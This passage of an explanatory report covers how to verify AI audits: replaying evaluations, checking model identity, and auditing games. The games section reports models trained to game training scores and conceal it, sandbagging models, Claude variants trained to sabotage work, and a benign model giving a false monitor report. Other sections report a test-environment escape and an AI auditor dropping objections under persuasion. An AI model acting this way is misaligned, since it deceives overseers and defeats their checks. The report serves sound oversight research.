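| Running an evaluation | Moderately, given access to the model | Yes, if the auditor can't tell which runs somebody will repeat | Only if the tester has planted a fault, otherwise there are just two scores to compare |
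| A whole audit | No | Hardly, with weeks of interviews at a real company | Only for planted faults |
| Judging catastrophic risk | No | Hardly, for the same reason | No |

Whole audits are also hard to test blind because there are so few of them. Houston handles enough cases that a 5% quota produces dozens of tests a month. At that rate, an AI auditor that completes five audits a year would face one fake audit every four years, and could probably recognise it.

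Transcripts are much more promising. Suppose an overseer adds 40 control transcripts to an investigation like METR's of the Hugging Face break-in. Experts have confirmed misconduct in 20 of them, and the other 20 are clean. The auditor knows that there are controls but not which transcripts they are. If it catches 15 of the 20 planted cases, its chance of finding misconduct is about 75%. If it also reports 60 real cases, the true number is probably nearer 80. This estimate assumes that the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones and that the auditor doesn't flag innocent transcripts. The clean controls test the second assumption.

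## How to re-run an AI evaluation, and what a match proves

Hidden control transcripts test how well an auditor reads evidence, but not whether the auditor produced it properly. Checking that requires repeating the evaluation, and AI auditing has no settled way to do this. Practices that make evaluations reproducible are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from early 2026. The closest working precedent is MLPerf, a contest in which companies submit measurements of how fast their computers run AI models, and auditors and rivals check the results.

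### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Suppose one of the auditor's 200 evaluations is a hacking test with 40 break-in exercises and five attempts at each. The auditor reports that 60 of the 200 attempts succeeded. A second party, the replayer, can re-score the stored transcripts, re-run the test with the auditor's code, or rebuild the test from its written description.

Re-scoring stored answers takes the least work of any re-run, because it needs no access to the model. It can expose a miscount or a bad grader, but not invented transcripts. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes how stored answers to a multiple-choice test were re-scored, once by an AI grader and once by a program that looked for the chosen letter. The two methods agreed on every question for two open models. They disagreed only on a third model, GPT-5-nano, because the program could not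 read 10% of its answers.

An AI grader can change between the two scorings, for instance when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers how to tell such a change from a change in the tested system. A simple precaution is to keep some old transcripts with known scores. If the grader now scores those differently, the grader has changed.

Re-running produces new transcripts with the auditor's code and settings, so it can expose results that the auditor invented or copied from an earlier job. Rebuilding takes the most work, because the replayer has to write new code. It is the best way to find errors in the auditor's code, but a mismatch is harder to interpret, since the two versions may differ in ways that the description left out. For example, OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic has used 489 or all 500.

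### What the auditor seals first

As the KPMG case showed, the auditor has to lock the files before anyone draws the sample. The auditor can do this by giving an outsider hashes of the files instead of copies. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The files stay confidential, but the auditor can't alter them unnoticed.

| What the auditor seals | Details | Why it matters |
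|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, ideally with a hash of its parameters | The developer could supply a different model later |
| Prompts | Full text, including standing instructions | New wording can change the score |
| Tools | Programs, versions, network access and time limits | A missing tool can make an exercise impossible |
| Sampling settings | Degree of randomness, length limits, number of attempts and random seeds | More attempts or longer answers can raise the score |
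| Grader | Scoring rules, or the grader model's version and instructions | A stricter grader lowers the score |
| Logs | Every transcript, including those from discarded runs | The auditor could run the test many times and report one result |

Evaluators often adjust a test after seeing early results, for example to stop a model from refusing the task. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

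Discarded runs matter because a replay is bad at exposing selective reporting. If the model's true success rate is 30%, an auditor who runs the hacking test ten times and reports the lowest score will report about 25% on average. If a replay then gets 30%, the gap will not look suspicious, because two honest runs often differ by five points. MLPerf limits such selection by giving entrants their random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices, about a week before the deadline. An overseer could issue seeds to an AI auditor in the same way.

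The auditor must also keep all these records where the tested model can't read or change them, because access might let the model improve its own score. OpenAI's models have reportedly already escaped a test environment, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### Equal access, and who must not know what

Once the overseer has drawn the sample, the replayer needs the same access the first auditor had. For instance, if the first auditor tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, a replay on the public version may get a lower score because the model refuses to help.

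Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* describes how an auditor re-runs tests of computer speed. The auditor and the company sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company lets the auditor connect to the machine remotely or watch its screen. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the original entry, picks tests at will or at random, and runs them with the company's help. This takes at least four hours and sometimes several days.

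AI developers have promised much less. A review of their safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave OpenAI 25% for replication by third parties. The policy did not explicitly commit OpenAI to having any evaluation replicated, except as part of a deeper assessment that its own safety advisory group could request. An overseer should therefore secure a contractual right to a replay before the audit begins, when the developer doesn't yet know the result.

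MLPerf's auditors know the result they are trying to reproduce, but in a blind replay, the replayer sees the first scores only after sealing the new ones. If people grade the transcripts, they should not know which run each transcript came from. The first auditor must lock the files before learning what is in the sample.

It is harder to hide the replay from the developer, which can see the requests that reach its model and will probably recognise forty break-in exercises it has seen before. If the auditor had made up a low hacking score to please the developer, the developer could protect them both by supplying a weaker model for the replay. Decoy requests would make the replay harder to recognise, but checking that the model has not changed is more reliable.

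### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A replayer can remove this randomness by reusing the original seed, or by having the software always take the highest-scoring token. Even then the outputs may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token.

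The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one the software picks. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

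The order of addition varies because servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines post that identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all language-model services are inconsistent.

To fix this, the company published code in 2025 that gives the same result whatever the batch size. A replayer using the same model, software and hardware can then expect an exact copy of the original output. However, the fix makes the server slower. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), total output fell by 56% when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. Newer methods slow the server less. *CoRun* (2026) reports output 15% to 324% higher than with the earlier approach, with answers still repeatable on three large models.

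Repeatable output helps check that transcripts are genuine, but it doesn't make a score more accurate. If an unlucky set of seeds gave the model 50 successes when it would usually get 60, a repeat with the same seeds will give 50 again. A replayer should repeat a few attempts with the old seeds to check the transcripts, and run the rest with new seeds to check the score. Exact copies are harder to get in a hacking test than in a question-and-answer test, because the tools and target machines may respond at slightly different speeds.

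### Comparing two scores

Suppose the replayer uses new seeds and gets 84 successes in 200 attempts, against the auditor's 60. The success rate has risen from 30% to 42%. To judge whether chance could explain this, we divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between honest runs:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts, and p is the combined success rate, 144 out of 400, or 36%. The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so z = 12/4.8 = 2.5. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.2% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant if z is above 1.96, because gaps that large would occur 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

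A smaller replay may find the same 42% and prove much less:

| Successes in the replay | z | Probability of such a gap by chance | Chance of a significant result if the true rates are 30% and 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 50 | 1.6 | 10% | 37% |
| 42 of 100 | 2.1 | 4% | 54% |
| 84 of 200 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 168 of 400 | 2.9 | 0.4% | 82% |

With 50 attempts, the replay will miss a real 12-point gap more often than it finds it. So a non-significant result doesn't mean the scores match. Even if both runs give exactly 60 successes in 200, the true rates could plausibly differ by up to nine points in either direction. An overseer should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and make the replay big enough to detect it.

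Jiang gives 2% as MLPerf's usual limit for a difference in speed. For a success rate of 30%, that limit would be 0.6 percentage points, which allows a difference of only one success in 200 attempts. Two honest runs with different seeds would differ by more than that about 87% of the time. Repeated close matches may be suspicious. Three replays that each came within one success of the original would happen by chance about once in 450 times, so the overseer might ask whether the replayer had seen the first scores.

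The overseer also has to allow for the number of replays. Twenty replays of honest work have a 22% chance of producing at least one z of 2.5 or more. One such gap justifies repeating that evaluation, but not accusing the auditor.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which isn't quite true of five attempts at the same exercise. If the replayer reuses the same 40 exercises, the formula is too cautious. Suppose the model can't solve 20 of them and is equally likely to solve each of the other 20. Then only 100 of the attempts in each run are subject to chance, and z rises from 2.5 to 3.8.

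If the replayer writes forty new exercises, the formula understates the uncertainty, because the new exercises may be easier. If all five attempts at an exercise nearly always had the same result, each run would contain only about forty independent observations, and z would fall to about 1.1. A server crash that spoiled 30 attempts at once would also violate the assumption that attempts are independent. NIST recommends statistical models that can allow for differences between questions. When it analyzed results from 22 leading AI models, it found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely.

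Replays are expensive, so an overseer may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary significance test, an overseer who checked after every 20 attempts, up to 200, and stopped at the first significant gap would raise a false alarm about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to find a significant result, even when there is no real difference.

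They use tests based on betting, which remain valid however often the overseer checks the results. Suppose the overseer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the model's success rate is above 30%. Each success multiplies the money by 1.4 (42/30) and each failure by about 0.83 (58/70). If the rate really is 30%, the bets neither win nor lose on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The overseer can therefore stop and reject the 30% figure as soon as the money reaches $20. If the true rate is 42%, this takes roughly 100 attempts on average. This simple version treats 30% as exact, although the auditor only estimated it from 200 attempts.

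Zhou and colleagues' tests look for groups of cases on which a model performs badly, and can reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. They don't measure average performance, because an auditor who seeks out hard cases will make the average look worse than it is. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the betting idea behind these tests to averages.

### When the scores disagree

If the auditor counts 60 successes and the replayer counts 84, the gap could come from the runs or from the grading. The replayer can find out which by grading the auditor's transcripts. If the replayer counts 83 successes in them, the graders disagree. If the replayer counts 61, the runs differed, and the two sides can compare their settings and change one at a time until the gap disappears.

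They may not be able to isolate every cause. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for 15 kinds of failure in cybersecurity benchmarks. It recorded whether each failure occurred and, separately, how much it changed the scores, because a controlled comparison was not always possible. A report on a disputed replay could do the same, so that it still lists faults whose effects nobody can measure.

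If the two sides decide to run more attempts, they should agree on the number first and count all of them. Otherwise, whoever dislikes the result can keep asking for another run.

The MLPerf contest sets aside about three weeks for objections, replies and corrections before it publishes any results. Entrants first try to settle an objection among themselves. If a review committee can't reach consensus, the entrants vote. Each organisation gets one vote and can vote on its own results. Neutral officials break ties, or a random number generator does if none of them can vote. MLPerf still uses peer review, and AMD says the process validated its results in September 2026.

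Voting works in MLPerf because the entrants are rivals, so each has an interest in exposing the others' mistakes. In an AI audit, the auditor and developer may both want the first score to stand, so someone else should make the final decision. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the developer a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusion.

### Was it the same model?

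A model can change between two runs without anyone acting in bad faith. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug kept the model from outputting its most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. An evaluation run in those weeks could have underestimated the model's capabilities.

Matching benchmark scores are poor evidence that two models are the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared models with quantized versions, which save memory by storing numbers with fewer digits, and found nearly the same scores. The text of the answers is better evidence. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether a sample of answers from a service and a sample from a reference copy of the model could come from the same model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity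 Test* (2025), the auditor instead ranks the service's answer against the reference copy's answers. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

Karvonen and colleagues get a more sensitive test by reusing the random seed. Their method applies to software that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes these random numbers, so a checker with a trusted copy of the model can work out which token the service should have picked. For each token, the checker calculates

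gap = (total for the expected token) − (total for the service's token)

The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time for honest services. Rounding occasionally causes a small gap, while a different model causes larger and more frequent ones. The method requires no extra work from the service, and with 300 tokens of output it could tell heavily quantized models from the originals almost perfectly.

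But the checker needs a copy of the model's parameters, which most outside auditors don't get. The test is also weaker when the checker and the service use different chips. With one model, small differences between two kinds of chip made it hard to detect a slight change in the randomness setting.

Secure hardware can confirm which model was tested without revealing the model to the auditor. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer and the auditor load an encrypted model and an encrypted test, respectively, into such an environment. The hardware runs the test and signs a certificate containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later get a certificate that the model answering them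 is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and the model wrote about two tokens a second instead of 202. Most of the extra cost was because their secure environment could not use graphics chips. They expect a version that can use them to cost about five times as much as normal. They also had to quantize the model to make it fit, which lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 59% to 51%. The largest models need many graphics chips at once, which secure environments did not yet support. Everyone involved must also trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon's cloud business.

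A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the model or requiring trust in a hardware maker. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, one system took about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, proving a single 2,000-token answer would take two months. For now, an overseer with access to the parameters would do better to compare outputs, and one without access could use secure hardware if the model is small enough.

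### How a replay can repeat a bug

Suppose the auditor's grading program counts a break-in as successful only if the model writes the stolen password in a certain format. The model succeeds in 84 of 200 attempts but uses another format in 24 of those successes, so the auditor reports 60. A replayer who runs the same code on the same model will also get about 60, and both will be wrong. Their agreement is good evidence that the auditor ran the test and recorded it carefully, but not that the test measures hacking skill correctly.

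Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded such bugs in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks by editing the questions. Changing the layout or wording should not change a model's score, but changing the meaning should, at least on some benchmarks. They ran two small open models on 200 questions per benchmark, giving ten combinations of model and benchmark. They found five kinds of failure in their own code and methods, any of which could have produced plausible but wrong results. Re-running the same code would have exposed none of them. The last column is a judgement about whether a rebuild would have exposed them.

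| Failure | What happened | Would a rebuild from the description expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that never reach the model | On two benchmarks, one kind of layout edit left every prompt unchanged, because the team had updated one file but not another | Probably |
| Software that misreads answers | A program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | Yes, and so would re-scoring with a different grader |
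| Scoring that breaks the benchmark's own rules | On a bias test, a score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | Yes, if the replayer reads the benchmark's rules |
| Faulty margins of error | The code treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated | Yes, and so would recalculating the margins from the stored scores |
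| A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark | On another bias test, a score that stayed the same could mean a broken test or a fair model | No, somebody has to question the measure itself |

The team introduced one bug while fixing another. The new code scored a test of toxic language by looking up two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. For most questions neither word was there, so the code fell back on a default answer. Changes in layout and wording seemed to have no effect, as you would expect from a reliable benchmark. The team noticed the bug only when it inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

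Li and colleagues then applied six checks to the ten combinations, and none passed them all. Three were ineligible because the method did not suit the benchmark, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed numerical checks, and two passed the checks in place but remained exploratory. No combination could have passed all six, because the team had not fully implemented two of them, so the result is not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks. The study also covers a single case, so it cannot show how often audits contain such bugs. The evidence on margins of error is the weakest, since it comes partly from a model the team later dropped and includes no direct comparison before and after the repair.

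An overseer can look for bugs by having the replayer rebuild some of the sampled evaluations instead of re-running them. Auditors tend to reuse code, so one bug may affect dozens of evaluations, and rebuilding two or three of the 20 could be enough to find it. The replayer should still re-run the rest, since an invented score may affect only one evaluation.

Auditors can also disclose the bugs they find in their own work. Li and colleagues want every audit used as evidence for regulators or buyers to list these bugs, stating how each was found, which results it affected, how much the numbers changed and whether it arose during a repair. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* includes a similar self-check. Its code had copied the official answers into the models' responses, which cut the number of unanimous conflicts between the models and the answer key from 134 to 12. The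 researchers found and fixed the bug, but re-running the faulty code would have given 12 again.

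## Experiments in which AI auditors could be scored or compared

Rerunning an audit can show that the auditor's scores are genuine, but not what the auditor overlooked. Planted-fault tests can measure that, and AI researchers have run several, which they call auditing games. In other experiments, several auditors test the same model, but nobody knows the true answer. These experiments can still show whether the auditors agree.

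### People searching for a planted fault

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to game the scoring system used in its training and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that searched for the hidden objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate of such auditors could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. In another auditing game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the time, so they might also have missed a model that hid a dangerous skill.

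Anthropic has used an auditing game to test its own pre-release audits. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent ran the usual tests, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to classify each model as a saboteur or benign, and got all five right. Random guessing would achieve this once in 32 tries, or once in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs.

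The benign models show whether an auditor raises false alarms. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, but could not clear the benign ones completely. One of them had given a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

Without Bowman, the automated agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But many transcripts showed other kinds of bad behaviour, and the evidence of sabotage was lost when the agent averaged its scores and wrote its overall summary. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A reviewer of an AI-assisted audit should do the same, because the summary can omit problems that appear in individual transcripts.

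This test was easy because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Bowman also knew what kind of fault to look for, whereas an auditor of a real model has to consider faults that nobody has identified.

### AI agents searching for a planted fault

People can't play the same auditing game twice because they know the answer after the first time, whereas an AI agent can start fresh as often as researchers like. Skilled human auditors are also so scarce that Anthropic considers it almost impossible to recruit enough of them for meaningful statistics.

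Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI auditors from 2025. The first, an investigator agent, solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people still had to read through many suspicious transcripts. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so both of its success rates may be too high.

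AuditBench offers a wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either examples of it or documents describing it, and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It named ten possible behaviours at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

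The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58%. This tool used another AI model to write varied opening passages, which the model under test continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. A tool for steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. The steered model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

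Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four types of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Comparing auditors by their scores on planted faults is therefore fair only if the faults are equally hard. An overseer could make an auditor look good by planting easy ones.

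These experiments don't settle how much access an auditor needs. In the game from Marks and colleagues, Anthropic found that its agent relied on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, and did worse on average than ordinary chat on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

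The agent was also inconsistent. It identified one AuditBench model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, using a tool that picks out recognisable features in a model's internal activity. Two of those runs picked at random have a 53% chance of disagreeing, even though the auditor, the tools and the model were the same. An overseer who repeats such an investigation once and finds nothing therefore has little reason to accuse the first auditor of inventing a fault. Five independent repeats would find this bias at least once about 97% of the time.

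AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised if nine out of ten guesses are wrong. A real auditor who made nine false accusations for every true one would soon lose people's trust. However, larger models than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more of the planted behaviours.

### Government institutes testing the same model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems in the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three showed the model eight worked examples with each question, but the scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points.

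The institutes shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and the programs that extracted the final answers. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American institute's 96.4% and the British institute's 94.8%. About 60% of the mistakes that Singapore had first attributed to the model were therefore measurement errors.

On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3% in Britain's run, 77.5% in Singapore's and 82.7% in America's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompt. Debugging can't remove a gap that comes from deliberate choices. If a test measures a dangerous skill, the higher score is more useful, because a determined criminal will also try to get the best out of the model.

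The exercise was not blind, because the teams met every week and corrected their code after seeing one another's results. Comparing results this way is good for finding a bug that affects only one team. But a team may stop looking for bugs once its score matches the others, and a mistake that all three had made would have gone unnoticed.

A later exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), revealed mistakes of that kind. British, European and Australian teams agreed on common settings for two sets of hacking tasks, then varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompts or removing one of the model's tools made no significant difference to the success rate. More randomness in the output lowered the success rate of one of the two models, but the choice of task set had the largest effect.

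The teams also found faults in the tasks. The instructions for one task were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four of the ten attempts failed for this reason. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach. Every team would have run into the same faults, so comparing their scores would not have exposed them, and the researchers had to read the transcripts to find them. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is, which can lead to a false pass in a test of dangerous skills.

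In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026), institutes in Singapore and South Korea each wrote their own software to run the same evaluation. Both tested the same three AI models on 12 office tasks, such as writing welcome emails from files that also contained passwords, and used the same pass criteria and AI judge. Each institute ran every model ten times on each task. The table shows how often a model did everything correctly without mishandling any data.

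| Tasks | Model | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six designed by Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| | B | 58% | 35% |
| | C | 23% | 27% |
| Six designed by South Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| | B | 36% | 32% |
| | C | 19% | 18% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and in the sixth they are 23 points apart. Both institutes found that model B met the most safety criteria on both sets of tasks. On the Korean tasks, Singapore's institute found model B most accurate, while South Korea's found model A most accurate.

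Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the institutes treated unfinished runs. On the Korean tasks, model C met 90% of the accuracy criteria in Singapore's results and 74% in South Korea's. But Singapore had left out eight runs that hit its step limit, while South Korea had no such runs. Counting those eight as complete failures would have lowered Singapore's figure to 79% and closed most of the gap.

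Tasks that a model fails early can also distort the safety scores. For example, a model can't leak a password in an email it never sends. Both institutes therefore left out safety criteria that no longer applied. On Singapore's tasks, this removed 13% of model A's criteria in South Korea and 2% in Singapore. Model A also looked safer in South Korea, where it met 88% of the remaining criteria, compared with 80% in Singapore, perhaps partly because it had fewer chances to do harm.

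An overseer who has an evaluation rebuilt should therefore expect some large gaps between the original and rebuilt results, even if everyone is honest. The two sides can avoid some of these gaps by agreeing beforehand how to count unfinished runs and criteria that don't apply.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This resembled peer cross-audit, but each company examined the other's models rather than the other's auditing work.

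OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. Anthropic's tests suggested o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

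Neither company had planted any faults, so the exercise can't show what either of them missed. OpenAI tested Claude through a public interface, although both companies switched off some outside safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI knew its own models much better than it knew Claude. For one test, it took hostile conversations that people had found to work against its own models and replayed them unchanged on Claude. Claude did well, but it may have weaknesses that those conversations would never expose.

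Rivalry can make a tester either too harsh or too lenient. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. OpenAI reported those errors, although ignoring them would have made its competitor look worse. Two companies might also go easy on each other because each is about to publish a report on the other. OpenAI and Anthropic published at the same time, so neither could answer a harsh report with a harsher one, but both could have held back from the start. Nothing suggests that they did, though this would be hard to tell without deliberately planting faults for the testers to find.

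The clearest benefit was a wider scope. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for bizarre behaviour and for how they handled whistleblowing, which OpenAI called specialised domains beyond the ones it usually prioritises. OpenAI was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and was already replacing the models tested.

### When the auditee answers back

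AI systems also judge evidence that others have produced, and they tend to be lenient. Seah and colleagues had two AI judges and human annotators mark the same records of AI agents at work in nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In some cases, an agent had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other about what counted as harm, so their marks were also an imperfect standard.

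An auditee may be able to make an AI auditor even more lenient. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports an experiment with 150 cases in which one AI system defended a decision and another audited it. The decisions concerned purchases, access to systems and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, the evidence fell just short of what the rules required.

When the auditee could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the auditee could reply, the auditor dropped its objection in 12% of cases, although the auditee had offered no new evidence. In one example, a model had performed poorly for small-business customers. The auditee admitted the gap but argued that disclosing it and doing more tests later would be enough. In DeAngelo's terms, an auditor that accepts this argument has found the problem but failed to report it.

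The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because an auditor that gave way 12% of the time without hearing any reply would have a 4% chance of making no mistakes in 25 cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the failure rate from 12% to 4%. All the cases were deliberately borderline, so failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary audits.

The post suggests that an auditor should be allowed to withdraw an objection only if the auditee supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why it is no longer needed. But an auditee can also be right without new evidence, for instance when the auditor has misread a document. A simple safeguard is to have the auditor seal its first verdict before it hears the reply, so that an overseer could see which verdicts changed and check the reasons.

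### No client to lose

The experiments measure different things, and only some of them can show that an auditor was wrong.

| Experiment | Is the true answer known? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A person sorts saboteurs from benign models (Treutlein and colleagues) | Yes | Finding faults, and false alarms |
| An AI agent looks for planted behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Yes | Finding faults, and consistency between runs |
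| Two institutes build the same test (Baek and colleagues) | No | Agreement |
| Rival developers test each other (OpenAI) | No | Neither finding nor agreement directly, but it can reveal gaps in scope |
| An AI auditee argues with an AI auditor (Strange Loop Canon) | Yes, by design | Whether the auditor sticks to a finding under persuasion |

None of these auditors, including the AI auditor that gave way to persuasion, had a paying client to lose. Bowman worked for the developer, but a correct accusation in the game counted as a success and did not delay a real product. The best experimental evidence on whether a commercial auditor would report a fault therefore still comes from the factories in Gujarat.

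In a similar experiment with AI auditors, researchers could give many auditors the same faulty model as ordinary paid work, and tell a random half that the client might hire them again. If one group reported the fault 90% of the time and the other 40%, about 13 audits in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Rates of 60% and 40% would require nearly 100 in each group, which seems unrealistic while so few organisations can do the work. The researchers would also need a developer willing to pose as the client, and money for audits done only for the experiment. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors, and such a fund could pay for the version with 13 audits in each group.

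## What happens when auditors must rotate

Financial auditors have worked under rotation rules for decades. The limits differ between countries and have changed over time, so researchers can compare audits before and after a forced change.

### Familiarity against knowledge

Florio (2024) sets out both sides of the argument in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*. Besides future fees, supporters of rotation worry that an auditor who works with the same managers every year can come to trust them too much and may repeat last year's tests out of habit. They say a successor has no earlier approvals to defend. They generally prefer rotating audit firms, because a rival can criticise the previous auditor more freely than a colleague can.

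Opponents reply that a new auditor may miss serious errors while learning about the client, and that an audit firm that knows when it must leave has less reason to learn things it can't use elsewhere.

A new auditor may report a larger share of the faults it finds, but find so many fewer that audit quality doesn't improve. Suppose a long-serving auditor finds 80% of faults and reports 60% of those, while its successor finds 60% and reports 80%. Each reports 48% of all faults, so audit quality is the same. When a study finds that rotation made no difference, two large effects may have cancelled out.

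A time limit also does little for a firm's independence in the early years of its term. If an audit brings in $200,000 of profit a year, a firm one year into a ten-year term still has $1.8 million of future profit to protect.

### The rules

American accountants began rotating lead audit partners in 1978, with a limit of seven years. After Enron's collapse, Congress cut the limit to five years, and the SEC required a five-year break before a partner could return. The rule covers the lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead's work. It took effect for lead partners in financial years beginning after May 2003, and for review partners a year later.

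The United States has never required listed companies to rotate audit firms. The PCAOB raised the idea in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a requirement. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB did not pursue the idea.

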